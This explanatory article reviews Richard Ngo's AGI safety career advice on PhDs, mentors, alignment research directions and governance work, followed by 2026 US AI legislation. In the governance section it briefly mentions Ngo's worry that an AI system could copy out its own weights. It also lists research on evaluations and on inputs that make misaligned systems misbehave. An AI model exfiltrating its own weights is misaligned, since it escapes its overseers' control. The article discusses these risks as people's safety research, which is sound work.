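# Richard Ngo's AGI safety career advice: PhDs, AI labs and independent work

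## Ngo's career and early views on PhDs, 2017 to 2021

Richard Ngo is a researcher in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI systems. In May 2023, while working at OpenAI, he published *AGI safety career advice*, a post collecting the advice he most often gave people who asked how to enter the field. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, or better. After some remarks on general mindset, Ngo divides the work into alignment research and governance. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Governance work includes research, company policy and government work on how advanced AI should be developed and used.

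Only one sentence of Ngo's 2023 post concerns PhDs, so his earlier career and writing reveal more about his views on them and on joining an AI lab without one. He had worked at one lab without a doctorate, started a doctorate, and left it after a year to join a second lab. In the 2023 post he also refers readers to a more general piece of career advice he wrote two years earlier, which draws its lessons almost entirely from his own history.

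### From Oxford to OpenAI

Ngo arrived at Oxford in 2014 to study computer science and philosophy. There he became involved in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge in 2017-18. In *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* (2021), he recalls reading that AI safety was short of talent and concluding that it would be very easy to get in. He felt disillusioned when people advised him that a PhD would be useful first, though he later called the advice very reasonable.

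He got in without one. After the master's he interned at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and then spent two years as a research engineer on the safety team of DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London. The Org, a site of professional profiles, dates that job from October 2018 to September 2020. Research engineers build and run experiments, often without having a PhD. Ngo said on the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that he had worked with the DeepMind researcher Jan Leike on early reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the simplest version of this method, a person compares two video clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and a learning algorithm then trains the robot to maximise the predicted score.

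Ngo had assumed that the field would make more sense from the inside. Instead he found some mistakes in its basic premises, and unresolved questions such as what "AGI" means and what the arguments that it could threaten human existence are based on. He decided to leave DeepMind before he had any offer from OpenAI, and returned to Cambridge for a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning. He studied how closely the development of AI resembles the evolution of human intelligence. He told Manifold that his subject was barely a field, and that he mostly poked around at things he found interesting.

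In a late 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation close to effective altruism, Ngo said he chose a PhD because he wanted time to think about these questions and thought he might as well get a degree out of it. British PhDs can take three years, compared with five or six in the United States, and students can start on their own project immediately. His supervisors came mostly from the philosophy of science and knew less about AI, but he valued them as very careful thinkers.

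In January 2021 Ngo still wrote as though he would finish his PhD. Later that year OpenAI offered him a job, and he left Cambridge to work on AI governance. He told 80,000 Hours that finishing would have been a reasonable choice, but that the offer was significantly better for him personally because it was the kind of job he would have wanted after the degree anyway. He also thought that people often get most of the value of something in about the first year. His first year had taught him to lead his own research and to take more care over difficult conceptual problems, and he expected diminishing returns from the rest. By March 2022, when he appeared on AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he was leading a team at OpenAI and hiring for it.

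Ngo was wary of reading this as a case against finishing a PhD. He told 80,000 Hours that his situation was unusual in several ways, including the philosophical subject, and that it was hard to infer general lessons from it.

### The usual advice, and two labs' attitudes to credentials

The advice that had disappointed Ngo was common at the time. Leike gave a detailed version of it in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the year Ngo finished his master's. Leike, who had a machine learning PhD himself, recommended one to anybody in a position to do it. Labs usually required their researchers to have one. DeepMind's safety team wanted to grow but could not find enough people who had a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience and were keen to work on safety.

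Leike valued the training in a PhD more than the title. Newcomers could learn the content of machine learning from free papers and online courses, but not how to do research. He described the PhD as a package of related skills that a researcher needs. He preferred a supervisor with time to spare over a famous one. He had noticed that people who tried to be independent safety researchers early on tended not to succeed, and that people often rushed into safety work at the expense of building their skills.

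Leike estimated that a PhD took five or six years in the United States and three or four in Europe, where applicants needed a master's degree first. Competition for places was severe, partly because so many senior academics had left for industry. He also accepted alternatives to finishing a PhD. Google Brain, then another of Google's AI groups, ran a residency that gave similar experience, and some students left halfway through a PhD for an industrial lab. Research engineers did not strictly need the degree if they were very good at coding, understood machine learning and kept up with the research, so Ngo's first job was consistent with Leike's advice.

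Leike was speaking for a team that wanted more applicants with PhDs, so he is a good source on what DeepMind looked for, but a less reliable one on whether a given student should spend five years getting the degree. He gave no figures on how people with and without a PhD had fared.

Ngo's later recollections of DeepMind match Leike's account. On Manifold, Ngo described the lab in those years as quite academic, full of people who might otherwise have been professors, and "much more focused on academic credentials" than OpenAI. OpenAI's staff struck him as weirder and more open to strange ideas. He worked there as a sort of in-house futurist with a great deal of intellectual freedom, and he thought that role would have been hard to carve out at DeepMind, partly because DeepMind wanted people to have PhDs. This is one person's memory of events five or more years earlier, but Leike's account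 of DeepMind dates from the time.

By late 2022 Ngo thought the PhD credential was losing importance across machine learning. He told 80,000 Hours that, because talent was so scarce, OpenAI and Anthropic would accept research leads, and even heads of big teams, who had no PhD and sometimes no undergraduate degree. (A research lead generates and chooses research ideas and directs other people in testing them.) He also said, as a weakly held opinion, that people in machine learning were plausibly staying in PhDs too long. This answers only part of Leike's case, because a lab that ignores degrees still needs people who have learned to do research somewhere.

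### Career capital

In March 2019, some months into the DeepMind job, Ngo published *The career and the community* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was writing for committed effective altruists, many of whom hoped to go straight from university to one of the movement's organisations. He urged most of them to spend the first few years of their careers, and perhaps longer, building career capital, in which he included money as well as the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make later work more effective. He worried that 80,000 Hours, by stressing a shortage of specific skills, would lead people to neglect other kinds of career capital.

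Ngo's argument assumed that people do far more good later in their careers, so a graduate's first job matters mainly for what it makes possible afterwards. New graduates also cost their employers money and take up their supervisors' time. His guess, which he labelled "very uninformed", was that people typically take six months to two years in a first job to become a net benefit. Someone who joined the same organisation after gaining experience elsewhere might be worth more than ten times as much as they would have been as a new graduate, though he was very uncertain about this too. None of these numbers is based on data, and Ngo flagged the assumptions his argument relied on most and asked for pushback. The argument also assumes that the graduate has decades of work ahead.

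He applied the same reasoning to PhDs. Ngo thought that choosing a topic effective altruists already considered important, rather than another topic in the same field, mattered less than it seemed, because a PhD is more useful for learning to do good research than for becoming an expert on a particular subject. He also thought that, for most skills, almost all of the best mentorship was outside effective altruism. His ideal for an aspiring researcher was a PhD with a professor who cared a lot about supervising the work and was good at it. He and Leike agreed almost completely on this.

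Ngo wrote that credentials are often overrated, and he did not recommend them for their own sake. He thought many people keep accumulating career capital without ever using it for the goals they started with. He wrote that people who are clearly an excellent fit and learn very fast should still go straight into direct work. He would encourage most people to move into AI safety only if they were fascinated, or thought they could become fascinated, by AI, safety, or hacking and building things.

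An 80,000 Hours staff member commented on *The career and the community* that career capital is most useful when it is relevant to the problem a person later works on. She cited one of Ngo's own examples, Jason Matheny, who she said could found CSET, a think tank in Washington, because his contacts and credentials were in national security and emerging technology. Equally impressive ones in corporate law would not have been enough. She suggested asking which of two options would put a person further along a priority path in five to ten years, and said that in her organisation's experience the narrower option did so more often.

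Ngo answered that they did not disagree much. Jobs that are both prestigious and relevant, such as a post at a top think tank, are few and hard for new graduates to get, so most graduates face a harsher choice between general and specific experience. He also thought that effective altruists had repeatedly tailored their careers to whichever jobs looked important at the time. The 80,000 Hours reply drew on practical experience of advising people, which Ngo's post did not. The dispute matters little for a future alignment researcher, because a machine learning PhD on a topic other than safety is directly relevant to alignment and also useful for many other careers.

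### Personal fit

Ngo was a few months into his Cambridge PhD when he wrote *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism*. In it, he said he should have given more weight to personal fit, by which he meant the combination of what someone is really good at and what they really enjoy. High-level philosophical arguments had drawn him to AI safety, whereas his engineering job at DeepMind consisted mostly of details: implementing specific algorithms, debugging code and scaling up experiments. He had enjoyed studying machine learning, but this work did not excite him, and even while employed as an engineer he was significantly more productive at philosophical work on safety.

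Ngo granted that doing a machine learning PhD before his engineering job might have helped, but he suspected that he would have met similar difficulties during the degree. Succeeding afterwards as a research scientist would still have required close attention to detail. He did not think he could plausibly have been world-class in either role, but hoped that he could be as a philosopher. In the comments he added that if he had been able to commit to a machine learning PhD instead of the engineering job, he might have done so despite his doubts about fit, and that "this would probably have gone badly". He did not regret his time at DeepMind, where he had learned technical ideas that stayed useful to him.

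Ngo cautioned that he might overestimate how much passion matters to people who can work steadily without it, because he considered himself unusually low in conscientiousness compared with the people around him.

Ngo also wrote in the post that, as a new graduate, he had been very keen to join an AI safety group immediately. He now believed that, for most people in that position, spending one or two years in research engineering elsewhere would do about as much good on average as joining immediately, because safety work had a steep learning curve and supervising inexperienced staff took a lot of effort.

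Lukas Finnveden objected in the comments that Ngo would then have missed learning from the inside that the field's foundations were unsettled. Ngo conceded that he would have been significantly worse off without starting in safety directly, but put this down partly to luck, since he had not intended to become a philosopher. The next reply was that such luck is some evidence, because if careers are unpredictable, it helps to be somewhere full of information about the things one cares about. Ngo agreed, but countered that AI safety was mentorship-constrained, meaning that a shortage of experienced people able to train newcomers held it back more than a shortage of applicants or money. People who trained in mainstream machine learning left more of that mentorship for others and also built a wider network. He ended by conceding that "similar expected value" was a bit too strong, "but not that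 much".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent several years in a philosophy PhD programme, left the first comment on *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism*. He said his own experience had taught him different lessons, and that he should have prioritised personal fit less. Ngo welcomed the counterexample and conceded that "all this sort of advice is inherently overfitted to my experience". In machine learning, an overfitted model matches the cases it has seen so closely that it does badly on new ones.

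The next day Kokotajlo elaborated that he had learned a good deal in graduate school, some of it useful, but plausibly less useful than what he would have learned at an effective altruist organisation. Looking back over five years, he thought he had done almost all of his best work on the side, for example in internships. He had missed several years of direct work and learning, which he called a high opportunity cost. He had also discovered, almost by accident, that he suited kinds of work he had no training in, and he said he would have explored more if he had worried less about personal fit early on.

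An economist in the same thread had begun a PhD specifically to explore, found the independent research miserable, and graduated as fast as possible. The economist was still unsure that starting had been a mistake, because the degree had led to a much happier job in the technology industry, one that required a PhD or long experience. If starting again, the economist would plan how to "fail early", since four or five years is a very long time to hate one's job. Neither of these two commenters nor Ngo was describing a PhD in machine learning, so their experience bears only indirectly on the degree that Leike had recommended.

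## The 2023 advice on alignment research: PhDs, labs and working alone

### Fit and feedback

Kokotajlo's doubts did not change Ngo's mind about personal fit, and by 2023 Ngo had put it first in his advice. He wrote *AGI safety career advice* for readers who already agree with him that AGI safety is the best use of their effort. He encourages them to choose between research, engineering, operations, politics and communications mainly by fit. He thinks the difference between a great and a mediocre fit "swamps" the other differences in impact between most pairs of AGI safety jobs, though he offers no data for this. If he is right, a general ranking of PhDs, lab jobs and independent work would not help any particular reader much, which may be why he never gives one.

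Ngo tells beginners to find out where they fit by looking for fast feedback loops, meaning work in which they soon learn whether an attempt has succeeded. That usually means a concrete project instead of more reading. How quickly they make progress is then evidence of fit. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had made a related point in the comments on *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism*, where he said that people predict their own fit badly, so they should try several areas and revise their guesses. This partly answers Kokotajlo, because people who test their fit by trying things are more likely to discover unexpected strengths like his.

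Ngo also describes a later sign of fit, a feeling of confusion or frustration that everyone else is missing the point. He felt this about the question of what the best argument is that AGI will be misaligned, meaning that it will pursue goals people did not intend. Other people feel it about a skill, and wonder why their colleagues can't just go through all the obvious steps. Ngo reports in the post that a few top researchers who read a draft objected that they had never felt this. One commenter who works on interpretability recognised the feeling, but was much more confident when advising others than in their own research, where doubt easily took over. A beginner can therefore conclude very little from not having the feeling.

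Ngo expects people who are good at something they don't enjoy to be rare. He suggests that such people carry on until even a string of successes fails to excite them, and then probably change direction.

His remaining general advice is to take the initiative. AGI safety was a young, small field, and when something useful wasn't being done, it was usually because nobody had got around to it. A friend of his had held jobs at four top alignment organisations, and none of those jobs existed until she proposed that the organisation hire someone with her skills. In 2021 he had told the same story about a friend with three such jobs, presumably the same person. The anecdote is good evidence that these organisations sometimes create jobs for people who ask, but it doesn't show how many people asked and were turned down. The friend also had three impressive jobs behind her by the time she made her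 fourth proposal. Ngo makes an exception for outreach and political advocacy, where he worries that overconfident advocates with little technical knowledge could come to dominate the discussion.

### Mentors, and the sentence on PhDs

Ngo claims that alignment research is limited by a shortage of mentors, so the main priority for anyone with little research experience should be to find the best mentor they can. They could do this by working in a professor's lab or interning at an AI lab, for example. Most of the best researchers and mentors were not yet working on alignment, so the best available mentor might well be someone outside the field.

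He then adds the condition that makes up his whole treatment of the doctorate. "PhDs are long enough, and timelines short enough", he writes, that students should make sure their mentor would be excited about supervising some kind of alignment-relevant research. (Timelines are estimates of how many years remain until AGI or a comparable milestone.)

Later evidence supports the premise about mentors. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that a lack of senior researchers able to supervise juniors was limiting what safety organisations could do and keeping promising candidates out. MATS has some interest in this finding because it trains people, and the interviewees were on the hiring side. However, the interviewees would know whether they had time to supervise another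 junior.

Ngo neither recommends a PhD nor advises against one, and he does not rank PhDs against jobs at AI labs. In this part of the post, he mentions AI labs as a source of mentoring only through internships. Working in a professor's lab does not require doing a doctorate, since undergraduates and research assistants work there too. He gives no figure for how short timelines are, and he does not discuss the degree as a credential. In June 2023 he told a commenter who worried about lacking credibility with AI companies that it was more important to aim for the skills themselves, meaning machine learning ability and the ability to get things done in large organisations. By the same reasoning, the training in a PhD would matter more than the title, but he did not say this about PhDs.

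In *The career and the community* (2019), Ngo cared more about good supervision than about a PhD's topic. He still put the mentor first in 2023, but he expected people to have less time after the degree, which is why his condition on supervisors looks like a reversal. As a rough illustration, a graduate with 40 working years ahead who spends five of them on an unrelated thesis has 35 left to use the training. If the work has to be done within ten years, the same degree takes half the time, and if it has to be done within six, one year remains. With less time afterwards, more of the useful work has to happen during the PhD, and that requires a supervisor who will allow it. Ngo himself gives the length of PhDs and the shortness of timelines as his reason.

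A few weeks before *AGI safety career advice* came out, the effect of timelines on PhDs was disputed in the comments on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. Tristan Cook agreed there that people should not plan around a single estimated date. Someone whose median estimate is ten years away, for instance, thinks AGI is as likely as not to take longer, in which case they would have more than five years to use a five-year degree. But Cook did not accept the conclusion in the title. Most estimates of the time to AGI had fallen in the previous few years, so he found it very plausible that fewer people in the community should now be doing PhDs. He suggested thinking of this as a higher bar for personal fit. Ngo's condition is compatible with that, but it concerns which PhD to do rather than how many people should do one.

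In 2021, Ngo saw the shortage of safety mentors as a reason to train in mainstream machine learning and leave the few available mentors to others. In 2023, he still advised people to look for mentors outside the field, but no longer wanted them to spend a whole PhD away from safety problems.

### Working without a mentor

Ngo acknowledges that people occasionally start doing great work without mentorship. He writes that anyone excited by the idea should feel free to try it, but should stick to types of research with fast feedback. He doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that quick experiments can partly replace a supervisor by helping researchers see that an idea is wrong before they spend months on it. Experiments are much less useful for finding out whether a research question is important.

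The longest comment on the post came from someone who had left a job, spent six months learning the necessary skills and begun independent research on neural networks. The commenter had been strongly impressed by hearing Ngo talk at a conference about the shortage of mentors, and had come to take some pride in managing without one. They acknowledged that they did not yet have strong evidence that their work was good or had mattered, and suspected that people are more productive in organisations or groups.

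The commenter also described how they made up for having no colleagues. Someone working alone can easily repeat earlier work that a colleague would have pointed out, so they kept a spreadsheet of all the models similar to their own and what other people had tried with them. To get some disagreement, they wrote imaginary meetings between an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no attachment to the project, and sometimes had GPT-4 play the parts. They expected most people who work alone to drift towards mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because it can be done on a small scale with existing tools. This is one person's account, given before the results were known. Leike had been similarly doubtful about early independent work in 2018.

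### Mathematics, code and conceptual research

Ngo thinks first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start research, and people can pick up the rest as they go along. Coding skill is a much more important prerequisite. People who come from physics or mathematics often assume they need years of theory before they can contribute, but Ngo considers deep learning a much shallower field than theirs.

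For people who have decided on alignment research but are not yet machine learning researchers, Ngo lists ways to learn, roughly in order of preference. The list starts with two intensive courses, MLAB and ARENA, followed by Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, Neel Nanda's guide to mechanistic interpretability, and replicating published papers. Replicating a paper teaches a beginner to implement an algorithm, debug it and interpret the results, and the next step is to try to improve on the original technique. Ngo says reading about the ideas behind alignment can mostly wait. A commenter who had studied Fortran in college and taken one online Python course asked how long it would take to become competent with models, and which courses to take. Ngo replied with a link to some resources but gave no estimate.

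These recommendations date from 2023. The people MATS Research interviewed in 2025 reported that AI automation was raising the bar for what a human has to contribute, so replicating a paper may impress an employer less than it did in 2023, though it could still be a good way to learn.

Ngo met many junior researchers who wanted to do conceptual research, meaning work on ideas and arguments that has not yet produced code, experiments or theorems. He writes that they should assume it is "useless until it cashes out in writing code or proving theorems", and that they will have to do that part themselves. Senior researchers with intuitions from hands-on work may be able to think mainly at a high level, but he warns juniors not to plan on it.

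His main exception is threat modelling, the study of how AGI might lead to catastrophe. In an early version of the post, which a reader called Lizka quoted in the comments, Ngo justified the exception by saying that threat modelling forces people to be concrete in a different way. He has since replaced this with the remark that most threat modelling is not concrete enough to be useful. The exception covers his own work, since the question he gives as his own example, about the best argument for misalignment, is part of threat modelling.

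Lizka asked for disagreement and got little. Nanda replied that the claim seemed strongly true to him. He is well informed, but he works on experiments with neural networks, and Ngo's list includes his guide. Lizka was also inclined to agree, though she had once heard someone defend roughly the opposite view and could no longer remember the arguments. Ngo expected objections from many "rationalist-type people", members of an online community interested in reasoning and AI risk, who he thought heavily overestimated this kind of research. Arthur Conmy knew of no writing that contradicted Ngo directly, but he linked to a post that did so indirectly by criticising most empirical approaches and being more open to conceptual ones.

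*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* offers a more developed alternative. It addresses people who want to solve the hardest parts of the problem, and tells those mainly looking for a job to go elsewhere. It assumes that nobody is remotely close to knowing how to find a solution, and makes no assumption about whether AGI will resemble current AI. If nobody is close and AGI may not resemble current AI, experience with today's networks could be a poor guide, and asking beginners for early code could steer them towards problems that are easy to code. The piece admits that it gives no evidence or justification for its advice. Ngo also gives no examples of conceptual work that came to nothing.

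Parts of Ngo's post seem to conflict with the rule. He writes that asking the right question is often more important than getting concrete results, and that a large part of inventing game theory was asking what the optimal strategy is in a formal two-player game. Asking such a question is conceptual work. He also tells beginners to look hard for the core intuition behind any research direction before they commit to it, because most research fails and a few successes account for most of the value. He calls this a type of conceptual research too, though its purpose is to guide a person's other work.

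His rule is therefore about what junior researchers should produce, and they can still think about whatever they like. On this reading, it is fairly safe advice for most beginners, who will learn something from writing the code even if their idea was already sound. Adam Gleave, who later made the case for PhDs in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, agrees that being only an "ideas person" in a technical field rarely works out. The rule is riskier for the few people whose problem can't yet be studied with an experiment or a theorem.

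### Research directions in 2023

In May 2023 Ngo considered three kinds of alignment research most promising: scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability and alignment theory. Scalable oversight uses more powerful models to produce better training signals. He most often recommended one form of it, debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Alignment theory looks for formal frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI. He was not optimistic about any particular approach to it, but thought even a partial success could be a big deal. He also saw value in threat modelling, in evaluations that measure how dangerous or misaligned a model is, and in searching for inputs that make a misaligned system misbehave. He thought newcomers overrated three other lines of work: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine has to learn what a person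 wants while helping them; John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that many different minds will arrive at the same high-level concepts; and work that relies on AI systems ignoring the long-term consequences of their actions.

Ngo had originally justified part of this last group by saying that he had seen compelling critiques of the core intuitions, and no compelling defences. A commenter followed his two links on natural abstractions and found that neither critique attacked the core intuitions. One critic called natural abstractions an important direction and was glad that someone was working on them. The other had independently arrived at the same dream years before and had hoped Wentworth would get further with it. The commenter argued that, if anything, this made the subject a better than average choice for newcomers. Ngo replied "Good point" and removed the justification.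 He kept natural abstractions on the list, but now describes these lines of work only as overrated by many newcomers.

Ngo notes that mechanistic interpretability is much easier than scalable oversight to do outside industry labs. He does not say so, but it follows that interpretability better suits people at a university or working alone, and that a student drawn to scalable oversight has more reason to join a lab.

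### Four options for one graduate

Suppose a mathematics graduate can code and has replicated two papers, but has never done original research. The graduate has two offers for a four-year PhD in machine learning, one from a strong supervisor with no interest in alignment and one from a good supervisor who would welcome an alignment project. The graduate also has an offer of a six-month internship at a lab, and enough savings to work alone for a year.

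Ngo's advice bears most directly on the choice between the two PhDs. The strong supervisor is the better mentor, and under Ngo's 2019 view that would probably have decided the choice. His 2023 condition favours the good supervisor who welcomes alignment, but he does not say how much better the supervision would have to be to outweigh a lack of interest. Because he asks only that a mentor be excited about some relevant research, it would be sensible to propose a specific project to the strong supervisor before refusing, though this is an inference from his wording. A professor who has never worried about AGI might still like a good proposal on interpretability.

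Ngo names internships at AI labs as a way to find a mentor, but anything more about this internship is inferred. If the graduate expects to have ten useful years, six months is 5% of them and a four-year PhD is 40%. The internship's topic therefore matters less, and the graduate would lose less time if research turned out to be a bad fit. If the university would hold the PhD place for a year, the graduate could do the internship first. However, six months is very little time to learn to choose good research problems. Gleave estimates in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that gaining the skills and experience of a research lead typically takes around five years. Much also depends on whether anyone at the lab has time to supervise an intern, which the graduate should ask about before accepting.

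Ngo explicitly permits spending the year working alone, provided that the graduate is excited about it and picks work with fast feedback. He does not rank this option last, but he says that finding a mentor should be the main priority for someone with this little experience and that people only occasionally succeed without one, so he would probably prefer one of the mentored options in most cases. The graduate could also use part of the year to look for a mentor. In summer 2026, for example, MATS offered 12 weeks with an experienced researcher, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. About three quarters of its participants go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months.

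Ngo's premises suggest choosing the internship, followed by the PhD with the supervisor who welcomes alignment. This order is an inference, and personal fit could change it. Ngo thinks fit matters far more than most other differences, so if the graduate had already finished a small interpretability project alone and had done badly under close supervision, that would count in favour of the year alone. Ngo did not explain how to weigh fit against his advice to find a mentor first.

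## The 2023 advice on governance work, and leaving OpenAI in 2024

### Three kinds of governance work

In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo treats governance as a separate career from alignment research, with its own ways to enter the field. He divides governance work into research, lab governance and policy jobs. He doesn't mention PhDs in this part of the post or tell newcomers to find a mentor, although a shortage of mentors shaped most of his advice on alignment.

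His main advice to would-be governance researchers is to pick one relevant topic and try to become an expert on it. He lists 24 topics that he wishes had a world expert on applying them to AGI, and he thinks none of them does. One is global tracking of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI models. A government that knew where these chips were would have a good idea of who could train a powerful model. Another is preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and Ngo also worries that an AI system could copy out its own. A less technical topic is where US controls on exports to China have the biggest gaps. He gives a paper by Baker on lessons from nuclear arms control as an example of great work, and would have listed that topic if Baker hadn't already covered it.

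Ngo strongly recommends writing about the topic as well as reading about it. He finds it very plausible that someone with no background could, within six months, write a post or paper that advances the field's understanding of how one of these topics bears on AGI, though he names nobody who had done so. His estimate depends on the topics being neglected, so it should become less reliable as more people work on them. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities already had staff working on chip-based mechanisms for governing AI and on China's access to computing power, and expected to hire another person soon, according to a comment by Erich Grunewald.

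Ngo expects newcomers to branch out gradually from their first topic and eventually do "strategy research" with much wider implications, but he thinks starting with strategy is a bad plan. He similarly thinks junior alignment researchers shouldn't plan on mainly conceptual work.

Two of the three groups of topics on Ngo's list are largely technical. Detecting tampering with a training run, for example, takes much the same skills as computer security. Another commenter, Roman Leventov, still thought the label "governance research" made the work sound literary rather than scientific. He wanted far more research on designing groups and institutions made up of people and AI systems, using game theory, control theory and other mathematical fields. Governance research therefore differs from alignment mainly in its purpose, and Ngo later described alignment as shading into governance.

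Lab governance means changing how AI companies behave. Ngo thinks leading labs are often willing to carry out proposals that "don't strongly trade off against their core capabilities work", but usually lack someone to do the work. Telling a lab to care more about safety generally fails. A newcomer does better to bring a specific request, the steps the lab would need to take, and the name of someone who has agreed to lead the effort. Suppose an employee wants the lab to test every model for a certain dangerous ability before staff use it internally. On Ngo's advice, the employee would bring the test, an estimate of the staff time, and a colleague ready to run it.

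Ngo admits that outsiders rarely know enough about a lab to make such proposals, but he expects a few important exceptions, where an outsider could become an expert on a topic and then propose something specific. He also thinks most effective altruists lack the skill of getting things done inside large organisations. When a commenter asked how to combine this skill with technical ability, Ngo replied that organisational skill matters more for influencing labs and technical skill matters more for alignment research. Someone with years of corporate experience but little knowledge of machine learning might therefore be well suited to lab governance.

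Ngo says little about government policy jobs because they aren't his area of expertise. He recommends following general advice on policy careers, then looking for ways to move faster, on the assumption that people will grow more worried about AI. Short master's degrees and policy fellowships are quick routes towards mid-career roles. Even a little visible AI expertise helps, such as any degree or job related to computer science or AI.

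### Plans against models

Ngo thought people working on governance overrated analysis and underrated proposals. They needed some analysis to see which factors would decide whether a proposal succeeded, but they could spend the rest of their lives analyzing. He was particularly doubtful about quantitative models of big questions, such as when AGI will arrive or how much computing power companies will have. He had yet to see one that substantively changed his opinion about which governance proposals were best.

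He supports this with a calculation. A very successful model might raise the probability he assigns to some proposition from 25% to 75%. That is only a factor of 3, whereas one plan for governing AGI could be 10 or 100 times more effective than another.

The factor of 3 comes from dividing one probability by the other. Odds compare the chance that a proposition is true with the chance that it is false. They are 1 to 3 at 25% and 3 to 1 at 75%, so the same shift multiplies the odds by 9. Dividing probabilities can also make a large change look tiny. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies a credence by only 1.1, but it cuts the chance of being wrong from one in ten to one in a hundred.

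The factor of 9 can matter when choosing between plans. Ngo's list includes detecting datacentres, and also regulating large training runs spread over many places, "if it becomes competitive with centralized training". Suppose a plan for datacentre inspections is worth 10 units if training stays centralised, a plan for regulating dispersed training is worth 30 units if training disperses, and each is worth nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks dispersal has a 25% chance should value both plans at 7.5 units. If a model then raises their estimate to 75%, the inspections are worth 2.5 units and the other plan 22.5, nine times as much.

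These invented numbers give the largest difference such a shift can make between two equally good plans. The difference would be smaller for most real plans, which would keep some of their value either way. Even so, a strong model could matter almost as much as the tenfold difference at the bottom of Ngo's range.

A hundredfold difference between plans would still be far more important than any such model, but only if people could tell which plan was better. Vasco Grilo quoted the calculation in the comments and asked what Ngo thought of using models to estimate how effective the plans were, but the thread contains no reply. If people use a model to identify the better plan, some of the factor of 10 or 100 is due to the model.

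Ngo also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the arithmetic. Models of big questions contain free parameters, numbers that the modeller has to guess, and even a few of these let people fit the result to what they already believed. A forecast of when AGI will arrive might need guesses about how fast algorithms will improve and how much computing power AGI will require. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 can find reasonable-looking guesses that produce that date. A model of how well a treaty would work would probably need even more guesses, so Ngo could have used this argument to answer Grilo. He would usually rather read a short summary of what the modeller learned, and he ranks his priorities as "plans first, insights second and models last". That order seems reasonable for a beginner deciding what to write, although the comparison between 3 and 100 does little to support it.

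### Are proposals or public support lacking?

Ngo advises people not to worry too much about political feasibility in early versions of a plan. He thinks almost nobody understands both how politics works and how strange rapid progress towards AGI will be. He also expects many options to open up later for people with concrete proposals ready. He still thinks it helps to understand what drives policy decisions today.

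Peter Park disagreed in the comments and proposed adding another category of work, raising public awareness of AGI's dangers, because he thought a lack of public support was holding governance ideas back. Ngo answered that the main obstacle was a lack of "good concrete proposals". He expected any lack of public support to "change by default as more powerful AI systems are released".

Park hoped Ngo was right but did not want to leave it to chance. He thought several measures on Ngo's list, such as global chip tracking, would be infeasible until many more people around the world were seriously worried, and a catastrophe might come before then. Ngo's claim that support will grow doesn't resolve this concern about timing.

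Another commenter, Akash, wanted more work on both proposals and support, but was more excited about building support. Ngo replied that he had not yet seen any concrete proposals. He thought advocates needed solid descriptions of the evaluations, not just a slogan about making labs pass them. He said recent advances in AI had created a great deal of political will "for free", and the best people could do with it was push a deeply flawed proposal for a six-month pause.

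Akash did not accept this as clear evidence, because the movement had also lacked relationships with the people who make policy. Akash considered some existing ideas concrete enough to start campaigning for, such as a federal agency that would regulate leading AI labs the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Laws often use vague language and leave an agency to settle the details. Akash was confident that the US government would find a way to monitor computing power if it really wanted to. Akash and Ngo mainly disagreed about how detailed a proposal has to be to attract support. Their disagreement affects whether a newcomer should spend the next year on research or on advocacy, and Ngo had already warned in the post about overconfident advocates with little technical knowledge.

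### Detailed bills, and no federal law

Political interest in AI governance fell even as models improved. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS contrasts the period when OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models, and governments met for an AI safety summit, with a later one in which the US federal government opposed state attempts at regulation. By then, international meetings had also turned to investment and adoption.

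It recovered in 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. The shift was most noticeable among senior officials, after the White House had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. This fits Ngo's prediction well, although it came three years after he made it.

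Advocates were also at work by September, when the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter urging the Senate to adopt binding safety standards. The organisations cited a summer of incidents involving AI agents, as well as several whistleblowers. More powerful systems made such incidents possible, but people had to publicise them, so the recovery can't be credited to new models alone.

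Proposals became much more detailed in the same year. In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three AI bills in Congress, including one to ban superintelligence, with no timetable for a vote on any of them. By 4 December, there were three serious bills on the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

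One of the three, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It is the only one with sponsors from both parties, and it is still a discussion draft. None of the three bills is law, but some states have enacted their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers those in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

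The federal record weakly supports Park and Akash. Detailed text has clearly not been enough to pass a law, but two of the three bills were only days old in early December, and Congress can fail to pass a bill for many reasons. Bullock considered an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. His objection is closer to Ngo's view, since a better draft could have removed it and more public concern would not have.

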